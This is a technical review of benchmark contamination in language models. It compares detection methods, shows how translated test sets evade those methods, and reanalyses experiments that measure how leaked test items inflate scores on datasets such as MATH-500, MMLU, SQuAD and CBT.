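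The method can also remove real cases of contamination. If several model families memorised the same problem, they all complete it and the method doesn't flag it. This is a serious possibility for a benchmark as old and widely copied as MATH-500. Anand also counts R1-Distill and Qwen3 as separate families from Qwen2.5, although R1-Distill was built on Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3 comes from the same company as Qwen2.5. Any memorised problems they share with Qwen2.5 would lower Qwen2.5's calibrated rate, so that rate is probably too low.

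Anand also recommends a minimum ending length of about 15 words. At the 60% cut, this would exclude about two-thirds of the benchmark, leaving 160 of the 500 problems. Of these, the rule flags 20 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (12.5%) and four for Olmo 3 (2.5%), so the gap between the two models remains.

### Models that do not recite what they saw

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B illustrates the opposite error. Given 60% of the text of each problem, its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed more than half of MATH-500 exactly, while the distilled model completed 2.6%. If the base model trained on these problems, they are also part of the distilled model's training history, and the test almost entirely misses this.

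The fine-tuning may have erased the memory or only hidden it from the test, as perhaps happened with Qwen3. Anand suggests that a distilled model could still benefit from contamination after losing the ability to recite, but says the results do not prove this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found more generally that post-training can weaken the signals that contamination detectors use.

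Anand also compared flags with a public corpus. Of the 346 MATH-500 problems long enough to check, 183 had a 15-word string from the middle of the problem in OLMo 2's training data. Most of these matches were in collections of mathematical text. Olmo 3's developers later removed benchmark items from those collections but not from general web text, so the problems found in web text are the most likely to be in Olmo 3's training data.

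The completion test flagged Olmo 3 on one of the 28 problems whose string appeared in a large web corpus, and on 16 of the 163 whose string appeared in neither corpus. The test therefore did not flag problems more often when Olmo 3 was likely to have seen them, although 28 problems is a small sample and OLMo 2's data are only a substitute for Olmo 3's.

Even a model that has memorised a text may rarely produce it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a newer book by the same author. The model gave passages making up 68.5% of the older book a higher probability than any original passage in the newer one, which is evidence of memorisation. But many of these probabilities were so small that the model would be likely to produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. A tester who sees only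 the model's text and tries each passage once would miss most of the other memorised passages.

### Translated test sets

A model can also learn a benchmark from a translation, and then it has no English wording to recite. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* describes an experiment in which copies of Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B were each trained on one benchmark's test set in one of seven other languages, then tested in English. The table shows Llama's results on MMLU. The last two columns give scores on two contamination tests, where higher scores should indicate contamination. One is the version of guided completion that hides an answer option. The other gives the model a question and measures how much of the wording of all the options it reproduces.

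| Language of the leaked test set | Accuracy on English MMLU | Hidden option guessed | Wording of options reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 4.8% | 73.3% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| French | 79.2% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The Spanish copy raised accuracy by almost 17 points, but both tests gave the contaminated model a lower score than the clean one. The hidden-option test also missed the English copy, so its failure on the Spanish copy is weak evidence that translation hides contamination. The other test provides much better evidence, because it easily detected the English copy but missed every translated one.

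The effect on accuracy varied. French copies of MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, raised Llama's score from 42.0% to 95.1%. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, an Italian copy raised it from 60.8% to 79.9%, but a Korean copy lowered it to 46.2%. The paper suggests that Llama's own poor translations may explain the unstable ARC-Challenge results.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) found a similar pattern with Arabic. They fine-tuned four small models on English questions plus none, some or all of an Arabic translation of the MMLU test set. With the full translation, accuracy on the English test set rose in all four models, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3 1.7B.

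They then tried a version of TS-Guessing that shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and checks whether the model gives the hidden option's original position. Chance is 25%. Llama 3.2 1B gave the original position 64.5% of the time after training on half the translation, but only 45.6% of the time after training on all of it. Qwen's rate stayed near or below chance, and Mistral's stayed near zero.

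Abbas and colleagues did not run the probe on models contaminated in English, so it might have failed on those too. The models that saw more Arabic test items also trained on more questions overall, so some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than from seeing the test items.

Translated test sets are common. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that 56% of the dataset and language combinations in its survey rely on translated content. A developer who removes only the English version of a benchmark could easily leave translations of it in the training data.

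### Five detectors on eight benchmarks

Tests that measure contamination well should mostly agree. Samuel, Zhou and Zou compared five detectors on eight benchmarks in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (COLING 2025). Three of the detectors rely on prompts: guided completion, a version of the Data Contamination Quiz, and a new quiz about the order of items. The other two need token probabilities. One uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens in an item, and the other checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark's original order than to a shuffled one. They could run these two only on the open models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, and not on GPT-4 or Claude 3.

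In the order quiz, the model sees one item and has to pick which of four others comes next in the dataset. None of the items are reworded, so a model cannot succeed by spotting unnatural phrases. Guessing gives 25%, and scores on most benchmarks were close to that. GPT-4 scored 24% on MMLU and 22% on the GSM8K test split, for example, and its highest score outside the two older datasets, AG News and IMDB, was 36%.

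IMDB was the exception, with GPT-4 scoring 83% on the test split, Llama 3 86% and Claude 3 65%. Samuel and colleagues interpret these scores as significant evidence of contamination, but a simpler explanation is that neighbouring reviews in IMDB are often about the same film, so a model can pick the next review by looking for one that discusses that film. The quiz would need wrong options about the same film to rule this out.

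Guided completion gave inconsistent results across scoring rules and across studies. For GPT-4, counting matches flagged only the ARC-Challenge train split, while comparing ROUGE-L scores flagged the test splits of ARC-Challenge and IMDB. Golchin and Surdeanu had found enough matches to flag the IMDB train split and both AG News splits for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but Samuel and colleagues tested the same version and found no matches in any of those three splits. Each study used only ten items per split, so chance could explain much of the difference.

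Guided completion also failed to flag the GSM8K train split, although OpenAI used part of it to train GPT-4. Samuel and colleagues found one near-exact match in the split, and the threshold is two.

They also contaminated Llama 2 70B on purpose. They replaced the reference answers with step-by-step solutions, as developers often do in fine-tuning, and trained the model on the data three times. The table shows the two quiz scores before and after this training.

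| Split | Share used in training | Data Contamination Quiz | Order quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test | 100% | 29% → 33% | 26% → 24% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100% | 33% → 38% | 23% → 21% |
| HumanEval test | 25% | 75% → 76% | 28% → 14% |
| GSM8K train | 25% | 60% → 37% | 27% → 22% |
| ARC-Challenge test | 0% | 25% → 31% | 21% → 36% |

Training on the whole MMLU test set barely changed either score. The order quiz score rose most on ARC-Challenge test items, none of which were in the added data. Guided completion found four near-exact matches for HumanEval before training, but no exact or near-exact matches in any contaminated split afterward.

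Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz detected most of the exposure in their own planted-item experiment, but that experiment used copies without rewritten answers. The form of the leaked data may therefore explain some of the difference. Samuel and colleagues may also have trained the model too lightly for it to memorise the questions. If so, the tests missed the exposure, but there was no memorisation for them to detect.

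Across all the results, the strongest correlation between any two detectors was 0.32, between the quiz and the method based on the least likely tokens. The correlations among the three prompt tests were all between −0.07 and 0. This comparison is rough because it mixes accuracies, which contamination should raise, with p-values, which it should lower. But correlations this close to zero mean the detectors cannot all be good measures of the same thing.

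### What detectors assume about memory

Fu and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to detectors' different assumptions about what exposure does to a model. They reviewed 50 papers, identified eight such assumptions and tested three: that a model gives higher probabilities to texts it has seen, that it memorises their wording, and that its predictions vary less on them. The tests compared token probabilities for up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from the same source.

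For text from pretraining, the results were close to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. Average AUCs for different kinds of text ranged from 0.49 to 0.52 with Pythia 6.9B and from 0.49 to 0.53 with OLMo 2 7B. Fu and colleagues suspect that models mostly learn what a kind of text looks like, without memorising individual examples. Benchmark items may be easier to detect, because popular ones can appear in the training data many times.

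Fine-tuning data gave much more varied results. On one medical dataset, a measure of how predictable each text was to the model reached an AUC of 0.99. The measure of memorised wording scored between 0.41 and 0.49 on the same texts, so the first measure would have given clear evidence of exposure and the second none.

Fu and colleagues also compared seen and unseen texts from different sources. The results then depended mainly on which source was more predictable rather than on which texts the model had seen. They conclude, drawing also on earlier studies, that six of the eight assumptions can fail under some conditions. They did not test the other two. One of these is the assumption behind TS-Guessing, that a model can restore a missing detail from an item it has seen.

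Later work found similar problems with statistical detectors. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three methods that use token probabilities. The methods gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases. One often gave false positives when the suspect and comparison texts differed in style or content.

### What a positive and a negative result justify

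How much to trust a positive result depends on how the tester obtained it. The most convincing results are long exact matches that the same test does not produce on similar unseen items, and complete items that were not in the prompt at all, such as those ERNIE produced in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. From these, the tester can conclude that the model was trained on the item or a close copy of it, but not that the whole split leaked, or that the answer leaked unless the match includes it. A match on a few closing words, or a high ROUGE-L score without a baseline, justifies only further testing.

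A negative result is usually much weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose that half the items in a benchmark leaked, and that a test flags 10% of the leaked items and 1% of the others. A flag then raises the probability that an item leaked from 50% to 91%, while the absence of a flag lowers it only to 48%. If the detection rate stayed at 10% but the false-positive rate were 8.6%, as it was for exact match at 80% of the text, a flag would raise the probability only to 54%.

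Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting "no contamination detected" as holding only for the method and level of access used. They also ask auditors to state how they calibrated the detector, how often it gives false positives, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training data. A negative result would be more convincing if the tester first planted items in a copy of the same model and showed that the test could find them.

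## The same contamination in summarisation and question answering

Prompt tests check whether a model has been exposed to test items. To measure how that exposure affects scores, researchers need a second model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on those items. Palavalli and colleagues trained such pairs for each form of contamination they tested, on three summarisation datasets and two question-answering datasets. The effect on scores varied widely between datasets, even for the same form of contamination. Some of this variation comes from the comparison models they used.

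### The five datasets

The three summarisation datasets are XSum, SAMSum and CNN/Daily Mail. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles with bullet-point summaries. ROUGE-L scores for all three are on a scale from 0 to 100.

In SQuAD, the model reads a passage and writes a short answer to a question about it. *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the other question-answering dataset, the Children's Book Test (CBT), which is built from out-of-copyright children's books. The model reads 20 consecutive sentences from a book and chooses which of ten words is missing from the next sentence. In one example, Mr. Baxter warns a teacher called Esther that Mr. Cropper will cause her trouble, but Cropper is polite and friendly when she meets him. The last sentence reads "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little". The options include both men's names, and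 the correct answer is Baxter. Both datasets are scored by exact match.

### How the models were trained

All the experiments used GPT-2 Large, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each dataset and each form of contamination, Palavalli and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They made three splits of equal size: train, test and in-domain. The in-domain split contains items of the same kind that are not in the test split.
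2. They altered the test split to produce the chosen form, and added 10,000 texts from WebText, the collection of web pages that OpenAI had used to train GPT-2.
3. They continued GPT-2's pretraining on this mixture.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the unaltered train split.
5. They tested it on the original test split. The model always wrote the most likely next token.

They repeated the training with three random orders of the data and averaged the results. Four other kinds of model served for comparison.

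| Model | Further pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | None |
| Baseline | None | Train split |
| Contaminated | Altered test split and web texts | Train split |
| In-domain control | In-domain split, altered in the same way, and web texts | Train split |
| "Cheating" | None | Test split |

The baseline alone is not a fair comparison, because the contaminated model trained on twice as many examples of the task. It might do better simply because it had more practice. The in-domain control had the same amount of practice in the same form, but on other items. The gain over the baseline can therefore be split into two parts:

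contaminated − baseline = (control − baseline) + (contaminated − control).

The first part is the gain from practice, and the second is an estimate of the score effect.

### Practice accounts for most of the gain

The table applies this to verbatim contamination.

| Dataset | Baseline | In-domain control | Contaminated | Gain from practice | Score effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 19.41 | 44.19 | 52.06 | 24.78 | 7.87 |
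| SQuAD | 41.76 | 52.44 | 53.38 | 10.68 | 0.94 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 18.15 | 18.93 | 19.50 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| SAMSum | 25.83 | 26.39 | 26.98 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| XSum | 19.80 | 19.99 | 20.08 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

On CBT, the contaminated model scored almost 33 points higher than the baseline, but about three-quarters of this gain came from practice. On SQuAD, the gain was nearly 12 points, and 92% of it came from practice. Without in-domain controls, both gains would have seemed to come entirely from contamination.

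The smaller score effects may be due to chance. Standard deviations across the three runs are about 0.9 for the question-answering datasets and 0.3 for the summaries. For question answering, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 0.9 × √(2/3), or about 0.7. With so few runs, a difference must be about 2 points for question answering, or about 0.7 points for the summaries, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In the table, only the score effect on CBT meets this threshold.

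Even these thresholds are rough, because it is unclear what the reported standard deviations measure. They are suspiciously uniform for estimates from only three runs. If the true value were 0.9, such estimates would typically range from about 0.15 to 1.7, but for exact match, all 28 values for trained models lie between 0.84 and 1.01. The zero-shot models also have non-zero standard deviations, although they had no further training and their output involved no random choice.

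### Comparing exact match with ROUGE-L

An 8-point effect in exact match is not necessarily larger than a 0.6-point effect in ROUGE-L. Exact match marks a one-word answer as either right or wrong, so remembering the answer can raise the item's score from 0 to 100. In ROUGE-L, a summary that contains a few more of the reference words gains only a few points.

The cheating model was fine-tuned on the test items, and the baseline on a different split of the same size. The difference between their scores estimates how much direct fine-tuning on the test raises the score, which helps to put the effects on a common scale.

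| Dataset | Baseline | Cheating model | Gain from cheating | Score effect of verbatim copies | Share of gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 19.41 | 54.27 | 34.86 | 7.87 | 23% |
| SQuAD | 41.76 | 55.73 | 13.97 | 0.94 | 7% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 18.15 | 20.52 | 2.37 | 0.57 | 24% |
| SAMSum | 25.83 | 28.41 | 2.58 | 0.59 | 23% |
| XSum | 19.80 | 22.97 | 3.17 | 0.09 | 3% |

On this scale, CBT resembles CNN/Daily Mail and SAMSum, while SQuAD resembles XSum. The shares are imprecise, particularly for the summaries, but they don't support the idea that contamination matters for question answering and not for summarisation.

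Exposure can clearly raise XSum scores, since cheating raised them more than it raised scores on the other two summarisation datasets. But the same items had almost no effect when the model saw them before fine-tuning on other summaries, so the timing of exposure may matter as much as the task.

### Why the CBT result is uncertain

The baseline score of 19.41 on CBT is a poor measure of how well GPT-2 understands the stories. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, now called Large, without training it on the task. They put each of the ten options into the gap and chose the one that gave the most probable sentence. The model was right on 93.5% of the questions where the missing word was a common noun and 88.0% of those where it was a name.

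In the contamination experiments, GPT-2 had to write the answer itself, and it scored 1.19% without fine-tuning. Much of the 25-point gain from practice therefore probably came from learning to give an answer in the required form. A modern model that already follows instructions would gain much less from such practice.

The estimated score effect of 7.87 also depends on an unusually weak control. These are the CBT scores for all six forms:

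| Form | In-domain control | Contaminated | Score effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 44.19 | 52.06 | +7.87 |
| Distributed | 42.85 | 50.82 | +7.97 |
| Masked | 40.77 | 46.51 | +5.74 |
| Noised | 49.02 | 49.59 | +0.57 |
| Reformatted | 50.01 | 51.46 | +1.45 |
| Augmented | 50.46 | 49.09 | −1.37 |

Except with masked data, the contaminated models all scored between 49 and 52. The controls varied much more. The verbatim control, which practised on unaltered CBT questions, scored 44.19, while the control that practised on questions with irrelevant introductions added scored 50.46. It is hard to see why irrelevant text would raise the score by six points. If the verbatim control had also scored 50.46, the estimated score effect would have been 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

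The way CBT was built makes the comparison harder to interpret. The original test set has 10,000 questions from five books. A question and its passage average 474 words, so the test set would contain nearly a million words per book if the passages did not overlap. No ordinary children's book is that long, so the passages must overlap heavily. A sentence with a missing word in one question can appear complete in the passage of another, so a leaked question can reveal the answer to a different one.

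Palavalli and colleagues made their own splits and do not say whether the in-domain questions came from the same books as the test questions. If they did, the control may have been trained on some of the test answers, which would make the score effect look too small. If they came from other books, the score effect includes any benefit from exposure to the characters and plots of the test books.

GPT-2 had also seen some of this material before the experiment. Radford and colleagues found that one of the five original test books, *The Jungle Book*, was in WebText, GPT-2's training set, so they reported their CBT results on the validation set. They had removed Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages, from WebText. Palavalli and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 may already have been contaminated and call their estimates conservative. Earlier exposure would affect both the contaminated model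 and its control, but could reduce the effect of the new exposure.

The published CBT scores also contain an error or inconsistency. Palavalli and colleagues report both exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. An answer that matches exactly earns full marks on both, so average F1 should never be lower than exact match, but for the masked control exact match is 40.77 and F1 is 40.18. The effect of distributed data on the score also differs between the two measures, at 7.97 by exact match and 5.15 by F1.

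### The forms compared across datasets

The next table gives the score of each contaminated model, with the score effect in brackets.

| Form | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum | XSum | SQuAD | CBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 18.15 | 25.83 | 19.80 | 41.76 | 19.41 |
| Verbatim | 19.50 (+0.57) | 26.98 (+0.59) | 20.08 (+0.09) | 53.38 (+0.94) | 52.06 (+7.87) |
| Distributed | 19.50 (+1.09) | 26.48 (+0.16) | 20.12 (+0.27) | 52.76 (+0.86) | 50.82 (+7.97) |
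| Masked | 18.01 (−0.23) | 25.77 (+0.03) | 18.16 (+0.14) | 38.77 (−5.85) | 46.51 (+5.74) |
| Noised | 19.19 (+0.34) | 26.50 (+0.12) | 19.72 (−0.08) | 52.72 (+2.09) | 49.59 (+0.57) |
| Reformatted | 18.88 (+0.13) | 26.37 (+0.13) | 19.86 (+0.82) | 48.08 (−3.22) | 51.46 (+1.45) |
| Augmented | – | – | – | 53.58 (+0.64) | 49.09 (−1.37) |

Eight of the 27 score effects are significant by the rough thresholds above, where chance alone would produce one or two. Six are on the question-answering datasets: masked, noised and reformatted data on SQuAD, and verbatim, distributed and masked data on CBT. The effect of noised data on SQuAD only just reaches significance. The other two are distributed data on CNN/Daily Mail and reformatted data on XSum.

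Distributed copies, in which the test items were scattered among web texts, produced nearly the same scores as verbatim copies on every dataset. The largest gap was 1.24 points, on CBT. But the verbatim runs also included 10,000 web texts, so the two conditions were not very different.

### Masked data

Training on the reference summaries alone made almost no difference on SAMSum or CNN/Daily Mail, but lowered ROUGE-L on XSum by 1.64 points compared with the baseline. The XSum control fell slightly more, by 1.78 points, so the loss came from training on summaries without documents, regardless of which items they belonged to.

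For question answering, masking removed the passage. On SQuAD, this left a question and its answer, and the contaminated model scored 38.77, three points below the baseline. On CBT, it left the answer and the sentence with the gap, and the score rose from 19.41 to 46.51.

Palavalli and colleagues conclude that masked data generally leave a model at or below the baseline. They call this good news, since a file of answers alone could easily end up in a pretraining corpus, but say the question needs more investigation. Their conclusion fits the ROUGE-L scores and the SQuAD results, but on CBT the masked copies more than doubled the baseline score. Most of that gain came from practice, though the estimated score effect was still almost six points.

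The masked control gained 21.36 points on CBT but only 2.86 on SQuAD, perhaps partly because more of the CBT task remains without the passage. Hill and colleagues found that people need the wider passage to fill in missing names and nouns, but not verbs and prepositions, so a CBT sentence can be useful practice on its own. A SQuAD answer comes from the passage, so without it the model cannot practise finding answers.

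This doesn't explain why exposure to the masked SQuAD items lowered the model's score. The contaminated model scored 5.85 points lower, and 7.02 points lower on F1, than a control trained on other questions with their passages removed in the same way. It should have done better than the control if it had memorised the test answers, and about as well if it had not. Palavalli and colleagues suggest that models trained on masked data do badly because the format is so different from that of the test, but the control's training data had the same masked format.

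### Reformatted data

To reformat the data, Palavalli and colleagues put the summary before the document and turned SQuAD's open questions into multiple-choice ones. They made CBT's multiple-choice questions open by removing the nine wrong options from each.

The model trained on the SQuAD copies scored 48.08, well above the baseline but 3.22 points below the control, which was trained on other multiple-choice questions. Training on the test items in this form therefore appears to have helped less than training on unrelated ones. The added options may be responsible. A leaked copy of the question about Beyoncé's fans contains the correct name but also invented ones such as "The Beehivers", which the model could later confuse with it. Checking whether the model's wrong answers were often these invented options would test this.

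The CBT copies scored 51.46, nearly as high as verbatim copies and 1.45 points above their control. Removing the wrong options leaves only the correct answer, so the model has nothing to confuse it with. However, reformatting in general cannot explain the difference between the two datasets, because the two operations are opposites.

On XSum, reversed copies had a score effect of 0.82, compared with 0.09 for verbatim copies. The contaminated models scored about the same, 19.86 with reversed copies and 20.08 with verbatim ones. The effects differed because training on reversed items lowered the control's score to 19.04, while exposure to reversed test items did not lower the contaminated model's score.

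### Noised and augmented data

Palavalli and colleagues attribute the results for noised data to the quality of GPT-3.5's answers and summaries, which they scored against the references.

The explanation fits the summarisation gains over the baseline fairly well. GPT-3.5's summaries had a ROUGE-L of 28.73 on SAMSum and 24.90 on CNN/Daily Mail, both higher than the baseline model's scores. Noised data raised the model's score on these datasets by 0.67 and 1.04 points respectively. On XSum, GPT-3.5 scored 16.60, below the baseline's 19.80, and noised data lowered the model's score by 0.08. Palavalli and colleagues attribute this to XSum's reference summaries, which can be quite unlike ordinary summaries.

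But machine-written summaries of other documents helped almost as much. The noised controls gained 0.55 points on SAMSum, 0.70 on CNN/Daily Mail and nothing on XSum. The quality of the summaries may therefore explain how useful they were for training, but contamination itself added little to the scores. The same is true by ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. On CNN/Daily Mail, noised data gave a ROUGE-1 of 31.31, higher than the 29.84 from verbatim copies, but the noised control reached 31.16.

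On SQuAD, 74.56% of GPT-3.5's answers matched the reference exactly. Its F1 of 88.15 suggests that many of the others were close, like "Bey Hive" for "The Bey Hive". Contamination with noised copies gave a score of 52.72, only 0.66 points below contamination with verbatim copies. That score was also 2.09 points above the control for noised copies, which is the best evidence in these experiments that machine-written answers to test questions can inflate a score.

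The CBT results fit the explanation less well. If answer quality were decisive, practice with the correct answers should have given the higher score, but practice with GPT-3.5's answers gave 49.02, almost five points more. Only 77.21% of GPT-3.5's answers matched the correct ones, and since each answer is a single word, most of the rest must have been wrong rather than differently phrased.

Palavalli and colleagues state in their analysis that noised data raised scores above the baseline on all datasets, which contradicts their ROUGE-L scores for XSum and their own earlier discussion of those scores. They recommend that developers prioritise finding noised copies of test sets. Later work on models that process both images and text offers some support for this. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that such models scored higher on original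 test questions after training on paraphrases of them. However, the paraphrases changed the wording of the questions, while Palavalli and colleagues replaced only the answers.

For the augmented form, GPT-3.5 added text to the passages. Contamination in this form gave a score of 53.58 on SQuAD, the highest of any contaminated model on that dataset, but only 0.2 points above verbatim copies. On CBT, it gave 49.09, 2.97 points below verbatim copies. Palavalli and colleagues point out that the text added to SQuAD was relevant to the passages, while the text added to CBT consisted of generic openings like "once upon a time". But irrelevant text alone cannot explain the lower CBT score, because the CBT control was trained on passages with the same kind of openings and had the highest score of the six controls.

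### Testing the format explanation

Palavalli and colleagues explain the differences mainly by arguing that a model does better when its pretraining data has the same format as the test. The controls provide a direct check, because they were trained on the altered formats but not on any test items. The table shows how much training on each altered format raised or lowered the control's score compared with training on unaltered items.

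| Form of practice | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum | XSum | SQuAD | CBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.54 | −1.34 |
| Masked | −0.69 | −0.65 | −1.97 | −7.82 | −3.42 |
| Noised | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.19 | −1.81 | +4.83 |
| Reformatted | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.95 | −1.14 | +5.82 |
| Augmented | – | – | – | +0.50 | +6.27 |

Outside CBT, the results mostly agree with the explanation. Sixteen of the 17 differences are negative, though many are tiny. Masking, which changes the format most, always does the most harm. On CBT, however, training on three of the altered forms led to scores about five or six points higher than training on the unaltered questions. The clearest counterexample is the reformatted CBT items, which led to much higher scores than questions in the test's own format, even though they had no answer options and the test questions did.

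The explanation also mainly concerns practice. It can account for a score above or below the baseline, but the score effect compares two models trained on the same format. For example, practice on multiple-choice SQuAD questions was 1.14 points worse than practice on open ones. The mismatch plausibly explains that difference, but not the further loss of 3.22 points from seeing the test items.

Palavalli and colleagues link format to the score effect in question answering, where they note that verbatim, distributed and noised copies, which keep nearly the same format as the test, tend to beat their controls. They did so in all six comparisons. On SQuAD, the two forms that changed the format most had negative effects, which fits this explanation. But on CBT, masked copies had a much larger positive effect than noised copies, although masking changes the format more. Format probably matters,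 but these results do not support a general rule about which forms of leaked data inflate a score most.

### Limits of the experiments

GPT-2 Large is small and old, and Palavalli and colleagues note that exposure could have a stronger effect on larger models. Even the cheating model, which was fine-tuned on the SQuAD test items and their answers, got 44% of those items wrong. The small score effects therefore come from a model that had memorised little of the test, and may reflect this training set-up more than summarisation or question answering.

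The model also saw the test split at the end of pretraining, which may give it more influence than if it had been scattered through a long training run. Adding 10,000 web texts reduces this problem only slightly, since WebText has over 8 million documents. With so few other texts, the whole test split makes up a far larger share of the data than it normally would in a web crawl.

Fine-tuning on the train split could weaken the model's memory of the test items, but it could also make that memory more useful by teaching the model how to answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that such fine-tuning can raise or lower a contaminated model's score. Palavalli and colleagues did not test the contaminated models before fine-tuning, so their results cannot separate these two effects.

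Every contaminated model saw some version of the answers, so the experiments do not measure the effect of leaking questions alone. On programming tasks, *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found that leaking only the inputs during pretraining changed scores by less than 4% in either direction, with no significant difference from uncontaminated models.

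## From short labels to long solutions: test data planted in pretraining

Palavalli and colleagues added test items to the end of an existing model's pretraining. Other researchers have planted test items during pretraining, often in models they trained from scratch. This lets them control the number of copies, when the copies appear in training and the amount of other text. The answers in these experiments range from a one-word label to a mathematical solution of nearly 2,000 tokens. Answer length matters, but so do model size, repetition and timing, which also vary between experiments.

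### Labels and short answers

In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from a classification dataset, including half of the test items. They then fine-tuned the model on the train split and compared its accuracy on the test items it had been trained on with its accuracy on the rest.

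They define *memorisation* as how much better the model fills in the hidden label for seen items than for unseen ones before fine-tuning. They define *exploitation* as the difference in task accuracy between seen and unseen items after fine-tuning, which corresponds to the score effect.

On SST-5, where the task is to sort sentences from film reviews into five levels of sentiment, both effects grew with repetition. With 200 copies of each item and 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than 1, so the model could still recall some labels but its score hardly changed.

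Magar and Schwartz always leaked the label along with the text. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* compares leaked inputs with and without answers. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They added one copy of the test inputs to the training data for one version, and the inputs followed by the test prompt and answer for another. The table shows averages over three runs. SST-2 is a two-label version of the sentiment task.

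| Dataset and measure | Clean | Inputs only | Inputs with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 48.34 | 54.89 | 51.02 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 22.87 | 23.03 | 23.13 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-L | 16.44 | 17.91 | 19.49 |

The two label tasks were too hard for this model. About 56% of the SST-2 items are positive, so always answering "positive" would have beaten all three versions of the model. All three also scored below chance on MMLU. The 6.55-point gain from planting SST-2 inputs alone is therefore weak evidence that contamination raises scores.

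On the two tasks where the model writes its answer, leaking the answers at least doubled the gain. Some of this increase may come from practice with the prompts, because the leaked items contained the same prompts as the test and the experiment had no in-domain control. For example, a model that has seen thousands of articles followed by "TL;DR:" and a summary has learned to write a summary after that prompt.

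Adding replicas raised scores on SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD at first, but scores began to fall at around 10 replicas and in some cases were below the clean model's at 20. ROUGE scores on CNN/Daily Mail kept rising. On AG News, contamination brought no clear gain at any level. The researchers suspect that their ordinary training text already contained AG News items, in which case the "clean" model was contaminated too and the comparison could not show the effect.

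### Multiple-choice questions

In many multiple-choice tests, the evaluation software computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer, without the model writing anything. A leaked question can therefore change the result by making the right option slightly more probable than the others.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven such benchmarks: HellaSwag, PiQA, WinoGrande, MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Social-I-QA (social situations). They divided the questions into groups, inserted each group 4, 12, 32 or 144 times at random points in the training data, and left out 10,000 questions. The score effect is a model's accuracy on a planted group minus its accuracy on the questions left out.

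This only works if a planted question does not reveal the answer to an unplanted one. PiQA, for example, contains two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". After Bordt and colleagues removed such near-duplicates, a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on questions it had not seen, and a clean model scored 41.9%. Training on thousands of similar questions had made no measurable difference, whereas it produced most of the gain in the GPT-2 experiments on question answering. A likely reason is that Bordt and colleagues' models did not have to write their answers.

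The next table gives accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and data.

| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350M | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
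| 774M | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the 774M model's accuracy by almost 16 points. Bordt and colleagues estimate from this that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. In preliminary runs, a single copy often made a difference of one or two points, which was too small to measure reliably.

The larger models in the table also trained on more data, so the table doesn't show that contamination has a larger effect on bigger models and a smaller effect when there is more training data. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of the test data added 5 points for the 124M model and 20 for the 1.6B model. As the 124M model's training data grew from twice to 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the effect of 12 copies fell from 18 points to nothing measurable.

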